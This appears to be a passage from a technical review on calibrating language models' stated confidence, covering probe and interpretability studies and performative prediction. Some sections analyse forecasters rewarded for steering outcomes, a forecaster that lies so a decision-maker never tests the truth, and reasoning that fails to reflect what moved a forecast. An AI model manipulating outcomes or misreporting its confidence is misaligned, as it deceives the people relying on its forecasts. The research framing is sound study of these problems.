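
Guo and colleagues first compared the two models' output probabilities by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token predictions at each position in a response. The divergence was concentrated on the confidence digit. Predictions for the label "Confidence:" barely changed, and those for the average reasoning token changed little.

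Most of the total divergence was still in the reasoning, because it contains so many tokens. Suppose the divergence is 1 at the digit and 0.01 at each of 300 reasoning tokens. The digit then changes 100 times as much as any other token but accounts for only a quarter of the total. The comparison also shows only where the output changed, not where the calculation behind it changed. A model that had learned a new way to estimate its accuracy would also differ most at the digit, because that is where it writes the estimate.

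The second comparison uses the logit lens to examine how the prediction forms. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden states from earlier layers to show what the model would predict if it stopped there.

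The original model ended with most of the probability on high confidence digits, whether its answer was right or wrong. In the trained model, the probability shifted towards low digits in the late layers for many wrong answers, and confidence in right answers ended further from the maximum. Guo and colleagues infer that training changed a late step that translates an existing signal into a number. But the logit lens detects information only once it is in a form that the output matrix maps to a digit, so the model could have formed a new estimate in earlier layers without the lens detecting it.

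The third comparison uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models arrange the same examples in the same way. Let each column of A hold one model's hidden state for one example, and let B do the same for the other model, after subtracting each model's average hidden state. Then

CKA = ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ ‖BBᵀ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they are unrelated. At the confidence digit, it stayed close to 1 in every layer.

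### The contrast with an "uncertain" marker

Guo and colleagues trained a second model to write the marker "uncertain" whenever a step in its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earns 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earns −2 without it and 0 with it. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is 3.5p with the marker and 7p − 2 without it, so using the marker raises the expected reward when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. The marker therefore indicates only whether the model puts p above or below that threshold, not the probability itself.

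After training, the marker appeared in about 82% of responses with wrong answers, up from 46%, and in 36% of those with right answers, up from 3%. The internal changes also looked different from the other model's. The output probabilities shifted at and around the marker, and CKA fell steadily through the late layers. The two models' weights had changed by similar amounts and in similar places, so a larger update alone doesn't explain the difference in CKA.

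Guo and colleagues conclude that stating a confidence required only sharpening an existing signal, while the marker required forming a new internal state.

### Testing that explanation

The confidence results suggest that CKA can miss an important change. Mean confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.40, yet CKA stayed near 1 even at the last layer, whose hidden state largely determines which digit the model writes. CKA subtracts the average hidden state, so it cannot detect a shift that is the same for every example, and lowering the general level of confidence could involve such a shift.

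CKA also gives little weight to directions in which the hidden states vary only slightly. Suppose the hidden states vary along two independent directions, and the second has a tenth of the variance of the first. If training replaces the second direction with an unrelated one, CKA is still 1/(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.99, even if the second direction contained all the information about confidence.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, showed that CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, can miss changes in a real language model that make a probe much less accurate. They removed directions from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with those that varied least. They counted a change as detectable once the CKA difference exceeded the usual difference between two copies of BERT trained from different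 random starting points. This happened only after they had removed 97% of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified sentence sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

CKA can also fall without any important change. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a 2023 survey, describes an experiment in which moving a single example reduced CKA almost to zero, although the classes were just as easy to separate as before. The lower CKA of the marker model therefore doesn't prove that the model built a new internal state. That model went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which may account for some of the difference.

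Other results from Guo and colleagues suggest that much of the information behind the marker existed before training. A probe on the original model's hidden states caught 86% of wrong answers, compared with 88% for the trained marker system. 89% of the answers the probe flagged were wrong, compared with 80% for the marker system, though the marker system's model made fewer errors to begin with.

Guo and colleagues also tried patching, which replaces the hidden state at one position and measures how much the output changes. Patching the confidence digit had almost no effect, while patching random reasoning tokens had a larger one. They take this as a sign that the model assembles its confidence during the reasoning and only reads it out at the end. They call the evidence suggestive, since each patch changes just one token's state. Patching a reasoning token might also disrupt the response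 in ways unrelated to confidence.

Their mathematical argument adds little. They prove, for a simplified training step, that reinforcement learning only shifts probability among responses the model could already produce. But a language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, so the proof rules out almost no responses.

### Confidence in models without calibration training

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for an existing signal. The researchers studied models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B, without training them further. They showed Gemma a trivia question and its own answer, then asked for a confidence rating, to find out whether it computes the rating when asked or has already computed it by the end of the answer.

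Researchers found the direction in which a model's hidden states differ between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then shifted the hidden state along it. Doing this at the line break just after the answer, before the model had processed the request for a rating, changed its confidence rating, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. At the colon just before the rating, the effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35.

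The researchers then swapped hidden states at the line break between questions. Inserting a state from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had much less effect. The hidden state at the line break therefore carries information about confidence, not just about the particular answer. This information also explained much of the variation in ratings that the answer's token probabilities did not explain.

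So a model can form a confidence signal before anyone asks for it, as Guo and colleagues' explanation requires. But the signal that drives a model's rating may not reliably indicate whether its answer is right. Gemma's ratings had only a moderate AUROC of 0.71. Kumaran and colleagues also prevented Gemma from reasoning in these experiments, whereas Guo and colleagues' model reasoned before answering.

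The position patched may explain why the two patching results differ. Restoring the hidden state at the colon brought back almost all of Gemma's original confidence after the researchers had scrambled its answer, whereas patching the digit did almost nothing in the Llama model. A model chooses each token at the position before it, so if Guo and colleagues patched the digit's own position, the model had already chosen the digit.

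### Teaching a model to state what a probe reads

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a September 2026 study, tests more directly whether a model can learn to report a signal it already has. The researchers trained a linear probe on about 10,000 of Qwen3-14B's answers to TriviaQA questions. The probe predicts whether an answer will be correct from the model's hidden state after the reasoning and just before the answer.

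They then had the model answer training questions 20 times each, and replaced the confidence in each response, including any mention of it in the reasoning, with the probe's estimate. Another model filtered out responses whose wording no longer fitted the number, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35. They then fine-tuned a model on 10,000 of the edited responses, without reinforcement learning. They used log loss but gave the tokens of the final confidence three times the weight of the others.

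| Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.184 |
| Probe | – | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.081 |
| Reasoning model after fine-tuning | 72.9% | 0.031 | 0.926 | 0.096 |
| Pretrained model after fine-tuning | 74.9% | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.092 |
| Pretrained model, original numbers kept | 74.7% | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.173 |

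Always reporting the same confidence would have given a Brier score of about 0.19, so the fine-tuned models had learned much more than their average accuracy. The model in the last row was trained without the extra weight on the confidence tokens, but a model trained on the new numbers without that weight still had an ECE of only 0.033. The improvement therefore came mainly from the new numbers, not from fine-tuning itself. On three other sets of factual questions, the reasoning model's ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.135.

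The researchers turned to fine-tuning after their lightly tuned attempts at RLCR-style training on the same reasoning model failed. In the longest run, of 437 steps, mean stated confidence stayed above 0.9 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The probe's success suggests that the model had the necessary information but didn't learn through reinforcement learning to use it when stating its confidence, though RLCR might still work on this model. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that training failed because the model rarely stated low numbers. If so, Guo and colleagues' Llama model had a better starting point, since it already stated 0.3 or less for about 7% of its errors.

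### Learning to report and learning to estimate

A second experiment in the Qwen study compared training on the probe's estimates with training on the share of the 20 responses to each question that were correct. This success rate was the more accurate measure of how often the model answered a question correctly, but training on it produced a worse-calibrated model. To find out why, the researchers combined the ranking of one set of labels with the numerical values of the other.

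| Order of the labels | Values of the labels | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Success rate | 0.096 | 0.228 |
| Success rate | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 |
| Probe | Success rate | 0.075 | 0.145 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 |

On unfamiliar questions, most of the benefit came from the probe's ranking. The researchers think this is because the probe's estimate depends only on the hidden state, so a model can learn to reproduce it for new questions. The success rate also reflects differences between questions that the hidden state doesn't encode, and a model can only memorise those. In support of this, models trained on labels that followed the probe's ranking matched their training labels more closely. They note that this result doesn't prove the explanation, which they tested only on Qwen.

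Both studies suggest that calibration training mainly teaches a model to report information it already has, and the Qwen evidence is stronger. Fine-tuning greatly improved the model's stated confidence, but only until it separated right from wrong answers about as well as the probe did. On factual questions, its AUROC was slightly lower than the probe's (0.928 against 0.948 on TriviaQA, and 0.783 against 0.795 on the three other sets). It was slightly higher on the MATH-500 mathematics problems (0.872 against 0.864), as was that of a version trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on MMLU-Pro (0.843 against 0.828).

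Even so, the probe had to learn from graded answers how to convert hidden states into a probability, and the conversion depended on the kind of question. The probe trained on TriviaQA still ranked MATH-500 answers well, but its ECE was 0.398. Its estimates were far too low, since the model was right on 94% of the mathematics answers that the researchers scored. Learning to report a probability therefore includes learning a scale from outcomes, and that scale may not carry over to other tasks.

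When a model learns to report its internal signal, its reports share that signal's limits. The probe was much better at identifying questions the model could answer than at picking the right answer to a given question. Among responses to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.65. On multiple-choice questions where the model gave the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, the probe's average estimate was still 0.67, and the fine-tuned models were also overconfident.

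For the Llama model, fitting probes before and after RLCR training would help separate the two kinds of learning. If the model had only learned to report its confidence, the probes' AUROC would stay about the same, and the AUROC of the stated confidence would rise towards it. If the model had also learned to estimate its accuracy better, the probes' AUROC would rise too.

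## A trained forecaster whose internal signals differ from its stated probability

In the Qwen study, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's stated confidence did. Sarfati and colleagues made a similar comparison on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the developer Eternis had already trained to forecast. This model's stated probabilities ranked its answers as well as a probe did, but they were too high. Sarfati and colleagues call this overconfidence "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". Silico, a research agent from the interpretability company Goodfire, ran the experiments with human feedback.

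### Which reward Eternis used

It is unclear whether this model learned from a proper scoring rule. Chandak and colleagues rewarded OpenForecaster with accuracy plus a Brier score, but in describing their experiments, Sarfati and colleagues don't identify the reward that Eternis used.

The test prompts describe a score of −(1 − q)² for a correct answer with stated probability q and −1 − q² for a wrong one. This is the RLCR reward minus 1, so an honest probability earns the highest expected score. The prompts are only weak evidence that the model was trained with this reward, because their wording comes from the OpenForesight dataset and describing a reward in a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters. Sarfati and colleagues also list training with calibration-aware rewards as a next step, which suggests that they didn't think this model had received it. We therefore can't use their main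 results to measure how much miscalibration remains after training with a proper scoring rule.

### Equal ranking, different scale

Sarfati and colleagues trained each probe to predict from a single layer's activations whether the model's answer would be correct. They then sampled ten answers to each of 302 news questions and compared the best probe's predictions with the model's stated probabilities. They repeated the comparison on two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, without training them to forecast.

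| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The Eternis model's stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5 but too high above it. Answers with a stated probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 were right 44% of the time. A developer could correct most of this error with a short conversion table that maps 0.93 to 0.70 and 0.75 to 0.44. The table would keep the answers in the same order, so AUROC would stay at 0.758.

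Such a correction would improve the forecasts only modestly. The stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with about 0.23 for always reporting the model's accuracy of about 37%. If no group of forecasts was off by more than 0.31, the gap at 0.75, then miscalibration contributed between 0.009 and 0.029 to the Brier score. Perfect rescaling would then leave a score of at least 0.16, because the stated probabilities often don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

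The problem was larger in the two GLM models, whose probes also ranked answers better than their stated probabilities did. In some responses, the written reasoning revealed the answer or the probability before the probe's reading ended. When Sarfati and colleagues excluded those responses, the probe's AUROC advantage was 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, the latter within the margin of error.

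*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* cites evidence that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will commit to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The paper argues that the problem is therefore more than a wrong scale, so rescaling can't fix it. The Eternis model seems to be an exception, possibly because forecasting training made its stated confidence reflect the information it had about its answers. But it differs from the GLM models in more than training, so a fairer test would fit a probe to the same model before Eternis trained it.

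Raising the sampling temperature showed that the stated probability is largely separate from the sampling probabilities. Between temperatures of 0.2 and 2.0, the share of samples that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, yet the average stated probability stayed near 0.5. Accuracy also stayed at about 37% up to a temperature of 1.6, so the stated probability was too high from the start, but the greater variation in answers was not a reason to lower it.

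### The probe's advantage in calibration

The probe had help that the stated probability didn't get. Training it on graded answers largely fixed its overall level. Suppose a probe computes a score from the activations, adds a constant b, and converts the result into a probability pᵢ for each answer i. If yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the slope of the log loss with respect to b is

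Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ).

Training drives this towards zero, which makes the probe's average probability equal to the accuracy on its training data. This would happen even if the activations contained no information about correctness, in which case the probe would always output the base rate.

A fairer comparison would use the same graded answers to correct the stated probabilities. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared probes with confidence estimates computed from a model's outputs, and applied Platt scaling, a two-parameter correction, to both. After the correction, the output-based estimates generally had lower ECE than the probes, but a linear probe had the best Brier score (0.184, against 0.187 for the best output-based estimate).

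Calibration also depended on the type of probe. Probes that learned which tokens to weight most heavily separated right from wrong answers well but were persistently overconfident. Probes that used the covariances between activations separated them equally well and were much better calibrated. Both types used activations from the same model, so some of the calibration must come from the probe. If the activations do contain a single calibrated estimate, a probe can separate right from wrong answers well without finding it.

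The choice of probe may also have inflated the result. Sarfati and colleagues trained 756 probes, covering three types at 36 layers and seven positions, and appear to have chosen the best one by its results on the same 302 questions. They used separate validation questions to choose the GLM probes.

The probe was still better calibrated than the stated probability on questions from other sources, but by a smaller margin. Its ECE was 0.064 against 0.089 on Sky Sports questions, and 0.140 against 0.178 on a set from Al Jazeera. The probe's ECE on the Al Jazeera set was worse than the stated probability's 0.093 on the main test, so the probe's calibration doesn't transfer reliably either.

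### Removing and adding evidence

Sarfati and colleagues also checked forecasts against the evidence behind them. For 354 questions, they removed one news article from the prompt at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons with the original prompt. They averaged the stated probability over three responses to each prompt and measured how much the wording of the reasoning changed, beyond the usual variation between responses to the same prompt.

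Changes in the forecast were only weakly related to changes in the reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.215. In 460 comparisons the forecast moved by more than 0.05, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning showed no change beyond the usual variation. Sarfati and colleagues call this stealth influence, because the article seems to have affected the forecast without detectably changing the reasoning.

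The 23% could be too high or too low. Wording is a crude measure of reasoning, because a model can reverse its assessment of an article by changing a few words, or rewrite a whole paragraph without changing its argument. Some of the forecasts may also have moved by chance. The 460 large changes are 35% of the comparisons. If forecasts from the same prompt varied with a standard deviation of about 0.066, averages of three would differ by more than 0.05 in 35% of comparisons even if removing an article had no effect.

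Sarfati and colleagues also gave the model one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet, for each of 489 questions. The model followed the article and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, mentioned it but resisted it on 14.7%, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%, or 12 questions. A question counted as mentioning the article if any of three responses did, but even among individual responses that followed the article, just 3.8% didn't mention it. The model therefore usually mentions the evidence that misled it, and its bigger weakness is that it follows almost any plausible article.

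The probe followed the forecast more closely than the reasoning did. Across both experiments, the sizes of the probe's and forecast's changes had a rank correlation of 0.565, and the two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. In the 107 cases where the forecast moved but the reasoning didn't, the probe moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a "lie detector", which goes too far, because they trained it to predict correctness, not deception. A helpful article should raise both the stated probability and the chance of being right. The agreement between the probe and the forecast shows that they respond to the same evidence, but not that the model concealed anything.

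They also found that the probe's output changed by an average of 0.065 in the stealth cases, compared with 0.088 in other cases with equally large forecast changes. They infer that the model processes the two kinds of case differently. A simpler explanation is that the probe reads activations from the reasoning text, so its output should change less when the text changes less.

### Forecasting without reasoning

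If the forecast doesn't always follow the reasoning, it may have been set earlier. To test this, Sarfati and colleagues made a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answer immediately by inserting an empty reasoning section into its response. They compared these answers with ten ordinary responses per question.

| | Main test | Al Jazeera, late 2025 | Al Jazeera, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of stated confidence, with and without reasoning | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
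| Forced answer same as the most common ordinary answer | 67% | 64% | 56% |

Average confidence on each question was nearly the same with and without reasoning, although the answer differed on about a third of the main test's questions. The stated probability therefore seems to reflect how difficult the question looks more than the merits of the particular answer. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test, and less on the Al Jazeera questions. It mostly concentrated probability on the answer already rated most likely. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the right one only 4% of the time.

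This agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that a model trained only on outcomes can settle on an answer before it reasons. But it doesn't prove that the reasoning has no effect when the model writes it, because the model could reach similar estimates in two ways, one quick and one slow.

The forced answers also show how far the sampling probabilities are from predictions. Sarfati and colleagues divided the questions into thirds by how widely the model spread its probability over possible answers. In the most concentrated third, almost all the probability was on one answer, but the forced answer was right only about 54% of the time. It was right 35% of the time in the middle third and 9% in the most spread-out third. The spread was still useful for deciding when to reason. A classifier that let the model answer immediately on questions it had already settled saved 30% to 47% of the tokens,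 with no measurable loss of accuracy.

### A model trained for calibration

Only one of the study's tests used a model with a known calibration reward. Sarfati and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO, which rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately, and compared it with the original model on 580 answers to competition mathematics problems. The probes read the activations just before the final answer. The table compares each probe with the best alternative that didn't use the activations, chosen separately for AUROC and ECE.

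| Qwen3-8B | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best alternative | ECE, probe | ECE, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| After DCPO | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

After DCPO, the probe still ranked answers better than the alternatives but was no longer better calibrated. The best-calibrated alternative was the stated confidence after a correction fitted to graded answers, a comparison the forecasting tests didn't include. The best alternative for ranking was the probability of the tokens in the whole response, so the stated confidence had an AUROC of at most 0.865.

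Here the stated probability was worse than the probe at ranking but, once corrected, better calibrated. The Eternis model's stated probability matched the probe in ranking but was less well calibrated. Training apparently left some of the information in the activations out of the stated confidence. However, DCPO's calibration reward is not a proper scoring rule, so another reward might have worked better.

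Comparing probes fitted before and after training can also help show whether calibration training teaches a model to estimate its accuracy or only to report it. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.894 to 0.929, which is consistent with some improvement in the estimate itself. But the rise is weak evidence because the two versions of the model answered different prompts, and the questions used to train the second probe overlapped with those used in DCPO. Sarfati and colleagues caution that the results don't establish that training leaves the correctness signal unaffected.

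### An unexpressed estimate or a second predictor

Sarfati and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the model has a good estimate of its own accuracy but distorts it when writing the number. The results also fit another explanation. The activations contain many clues about whether an answer is right, and the probe learned from thousands of graded answers how to combine them. The model might never combine them that way itself, in which case the probe would be making its own forecast from the model's activations.

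*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) draws a similar distinction in a study of models whose intermediate steps contained corrupted inputs. A probe that detected the corruption could not necessarily predict what the model would do. The study left open whether the layers that produce the answer use the information the probe detected.

Many of the clues may also be visible from outside the model. Probes that read the Eternis model's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. The activations at that point are the same for all ten answers to a question, so these probes can only separate easy questions from hard ones. One likely clue is whether the news passages contain the answer, which a separate program could check.

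*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) measured how much a probe improves error detection over using the text alone. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on models of two sizes, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a text-only baseline. Combining the two was reliably better than using the text alone, so the activations contained some extra information, but most of the ability to detect errors didn't depend on them.

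Comparing answers to the same question removes the advantage of recognising easy questions. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in the reasoning added little across questions once the baseline included each question's difficulty, but they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. This is better evidence that the activations contain information about the model's own attempt, though it doesn't show that the model uses that information.

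For the Eternis model, the case for an unexpressed estimate is weak. The stated probability already ranks answers as well as the probe does, and a conversion table fitted to past results might remove the difference in calibration without revealing any hidden estimate. However, the two could have equal AUROCs and still rank the answers in different orders. If averaging a rescaled stated probability with the probe's estimate gave a clearly higher AUROC than either alone, the probe's estimate would contain information that the stated probability lacks.

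To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers would have to change the information and see whether the forecast changes too. Kumaran and colleagues did this with Gemma and found that shifting its activations changed its confidence rating. Sarfati and colleagues changed the prompt instead, which affects both the probe and the forecast, so it can't show whether one depends on the other.

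## When a forecast can change the outcome

A stated probability is an action that training selects for reward, even when it reflects all the information the model has. This hardly matters for football games and exam questions, since writing 0.7 instead of 0.5 doesn't change who wins or which answer is right. But other forecasts can affect the outcome. A newspaper that predicts a bank run may start one, and drivers who hear a forecast of heavy traffic may take another road.

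Proper scoring rules guarantee nothing when a forecast can change the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites a 1956 paper in which McCarthy explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Forecasts that break this assumption are called performative predictions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) credits the term to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, whose theory covers any machine-learning model that changes the data it has to predict.

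### A worked example

Suppose that reporting q makes an event happen with probability f = 0.2 + 0.6q. A report is self-consistent if it equals the probability it brings about. Here that requires q = 0.2 + 0.6q, so only 0.5 qualifies. The expected Brier score is

(q − f)² + f(1 − f) = 0.2 + 0.2q − 0.2q².

| Report | Resulting probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
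| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The only accurate report, 0.5, gets the worst score. In ordinary forecasting, the report can't affect f(1 − f). Here, reporting 1 instead of 0.5 makes the event more predictable, which lowers f(1 − f) from 0.25 to 0.16, while the inaccuracy adds only 0.04 to the penalty.

The Brier-only reward led models to give wrong answers for the same reason. A bonus for correct answers solved that problem, but a bonus for one outcome of a real event would give the model an incentive to cause that outcome.

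### Whether an accurate forecast exists

The economist Oskar Morgenstern believed that publishing an economic forecast necessarily invalidates it. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, three other scholars replied that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. For a yes/no event, the resulting probability can't be below the report when the report is 0, or above it when the report is 1, so some report must equal the probability it produces.

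Boeken and colleagues give an example where continuity fails. In it, the authorities impose social distancing exactly when the forecast chance of many Covid infections exceeds 0.5, and distancing always works. A forecast above 0.5 therefore prevents the infections, while a forecast of 0.5 or less allows them, so no forecast is correct.

More than one forecast can be self-consistent. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a bank-run example in which forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all are. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, even though a run is unlikely under one and likely under the other. The best-scoring forecast is 1, which is not self-consistent. Under the paper's formula, it raises the chance of a run to 0.946 and has an expected score of 0.054.

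*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that accurate forecasts can always be found efficiently, where accuracy is judged by a statistical standard called outcome indistinguishability. It also shows that these forecasts are often undesirable, so accuracy alone is not enough.

### How far the best-scoring report can be from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, an inaccurate report sometimes scores best, even when exactly one report is self-consistent. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, a best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never self-consistent.

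The size of the error depends on the slope of f, which measures how much the outcome's probability changes with the report. For the Brier score, setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives

q − f(q) = f′(q)(q − 0.5).

The gap between the report and the resulting probability is therefore small when the influence is weak or the report is close to 0.5, and it is never more than half the maximum slope, s. If s is below 1, the best report is at most s/(2(1 − s)) from the self-consistent one. Under the log score, the gap between the report and the resulting probability has a tighter limit of about 0.22s.

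*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a formula for the best report when the event's probability moves towards the forecast. The table applies this model to an event whose self-consistent forecast is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 always gives an expected Brier score of 0.21.

| Slope | Best-scoring report | Resulting probability | Gap | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
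| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.207 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.105 | 0.201 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.180 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.120 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.060 |

The gap grows with the forecast's influence until the best report reaches 1, then shrinks because stronger influence brings that extreme forecast closer to the truth. Weak influence also gives little reason to misreport. At a slope of 0.2, the best report improves the score by less than 0.003. If a forecast on a prediction-market question has a slope of 0.01, the gap can't exceed 0.005. The problem matters more for forecasts that many people follow, or that go to someone who can decide the outcome.

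Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

For yes/no events, they show that a specially designed scoring rule can make the gap as small as one likes, but such a rule penalises some errors far more heavily than others. With a slope of 0.6, an exponential rule that limits the gap to 0.02 penalises a small error near 2/3 about 150 times as heavily as the same error near 1/2, so a model trained with it might forecast badly near 1/2. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and that no rule can make the gap arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

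### Training on resolved questions

The forecasting experiments described earlier trained models on events that were already over. The outcomes were fixed, so the slope was 0 and a model could gain nothing by trying to influence them. Treutlein and Hudson argue in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that a model trained on historical data may therefore learn to match its predictions to its beliefs without learning to steer outcomes.

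However, training on resolved questions can't guarantee this. A model that reports the probability it expects and a model that picks the report with the best expected score give the same answers on those questions, but they can differ once people act on the forecasts. The first might look for a self-consistent report, or answer as if its forecast had no influence. The second would report 0 or 1 in the worked example. Hudson lists this kind of generalisation among four ways in which influence-seeking forecasts could arise.

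Developers may retrain a model on events that its own forecasts affected. Suppose the model in the worked example starts by reporting 0.8. The event then happens 68% of the time, so retraining moves the report to 0.68, then to 0.61 and 0.56, and eventually to 0.5. Each round treats past outcomes as fixed, so the process ends at the self-consistent forecast. In the Covid example, the forecast would never settle, because a high forecast prevents infections, retraining on that outcome produces a low forecast, and the low forecast leads to an outbreak.

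Developers can still reward influence if they choose between models by their live scores. In the worked example, a model that always reports 1 would beat an accurate one by 0.20 to 0.25. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) warns more generally that changing the training regime can reveal incentives that hadn't shown in a learner's earlier behavior.

### Training on live questions

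With live questions, the model publishes a forecast, the event follows, and training then rewards the forecast according to its score. What the model learns depends on how the algorithm uses that score. Suppose the model in the worked example reports 0.6, which makes the event's probability 0.56. An algorithm that differentiates the score while holding the outcome fixed lowers the report until it reaches 0.5.

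Oesterheld and colleagues point out that policy gradients behave differently because they also reinforce reports that scored well by changing the outcome. In the worked example, this pushes the report away from 0.5 and towards 0 or 1.

If the published forecast is the model's own probability, the c − p reward and CREDO's two-token readout should lead to self-consistent forecasts, because both treat the outcome as fixed. Rewarding a written number with an ordinary policy gradient would instead favour using the forecast to influence the outcome.

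GRPO may be an exception, because all the responses in a group share one real outcome. Suppose the model samples reports of 0.5 and 0.6, and the developer publishes one at random. The event's probability is 0.53 on average, and the report of 0.5 has a better expected Brier score by 0.004. If each report instead affected a separate event, 0.6 would do better by 0.002. Sharing an outcome removes most of the benefit of influencing it, because any change in the outcome also affects the other responses' scores. This holds only if GRPO's division by the standard deviation is removed, as that division pushes forecasts towards 0 and 1 anyway.

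### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes rewarding a model only for forecasts that nobody reads. With some small probability, the system hides the forecast, waits for the outcome and scores the forecast automatically. Otherwise people read the forecast, and the model gets a reward of 0 whatever happens. The model's expected reward is therefore highest when it reports the event's probability given that nobody sees the forecast, and the forecast can't change that probability.

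The model learns only from hidden forecasts, so if the system hides one forecast in a hundred, a hundred events provide only one training example. People also must not react to a missing forecast in a way that affects the outcome. If they ask a second model instead, the first model's best report is the probability of the event given that people read the second model's answer.

A larger drawback is that readers get a forecast of what would happen if they never read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The self-consistent forecast, which would have matched the profit after publication, was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden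 forecasts but not on published ones.

### Other remedies

A forecaster can also give a separate probability for each way people might respond. In the Covid example, the forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the authorities decide. Conditioning on the response in this way can guarantee that a correct forecast exists, but Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally still fail to elicit it.

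Hudson illustrates the problem with an example from earlier work. A decision-maker wants an outcome that has a 0.5 chance under action A and a 0.25 chance under action B. An honest forecaster leads them to choose A and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster that falsely gives A a 0.2 chance leads them to choose B and has a better expected score of 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie because the decision-maker never tries A. Choosing actions at random some of the time would expose such lies, but the decision-maker would sometimes have to take a bad action.

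Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring only the mismatch between the forecast q and the probability f that it brings about. For a yes/no event, one can observe two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, under the same forecast. The product (q − y₁)(q − y₂) has expected value (q − f)², without the term f(1 − f) that rewards making the event predictable. In the worked example, the expected penalty is 0 for a report of 0.5 and 0.04 for a report of 1. This method can't be used for an event that happens only once, such as a particular election or bank run.

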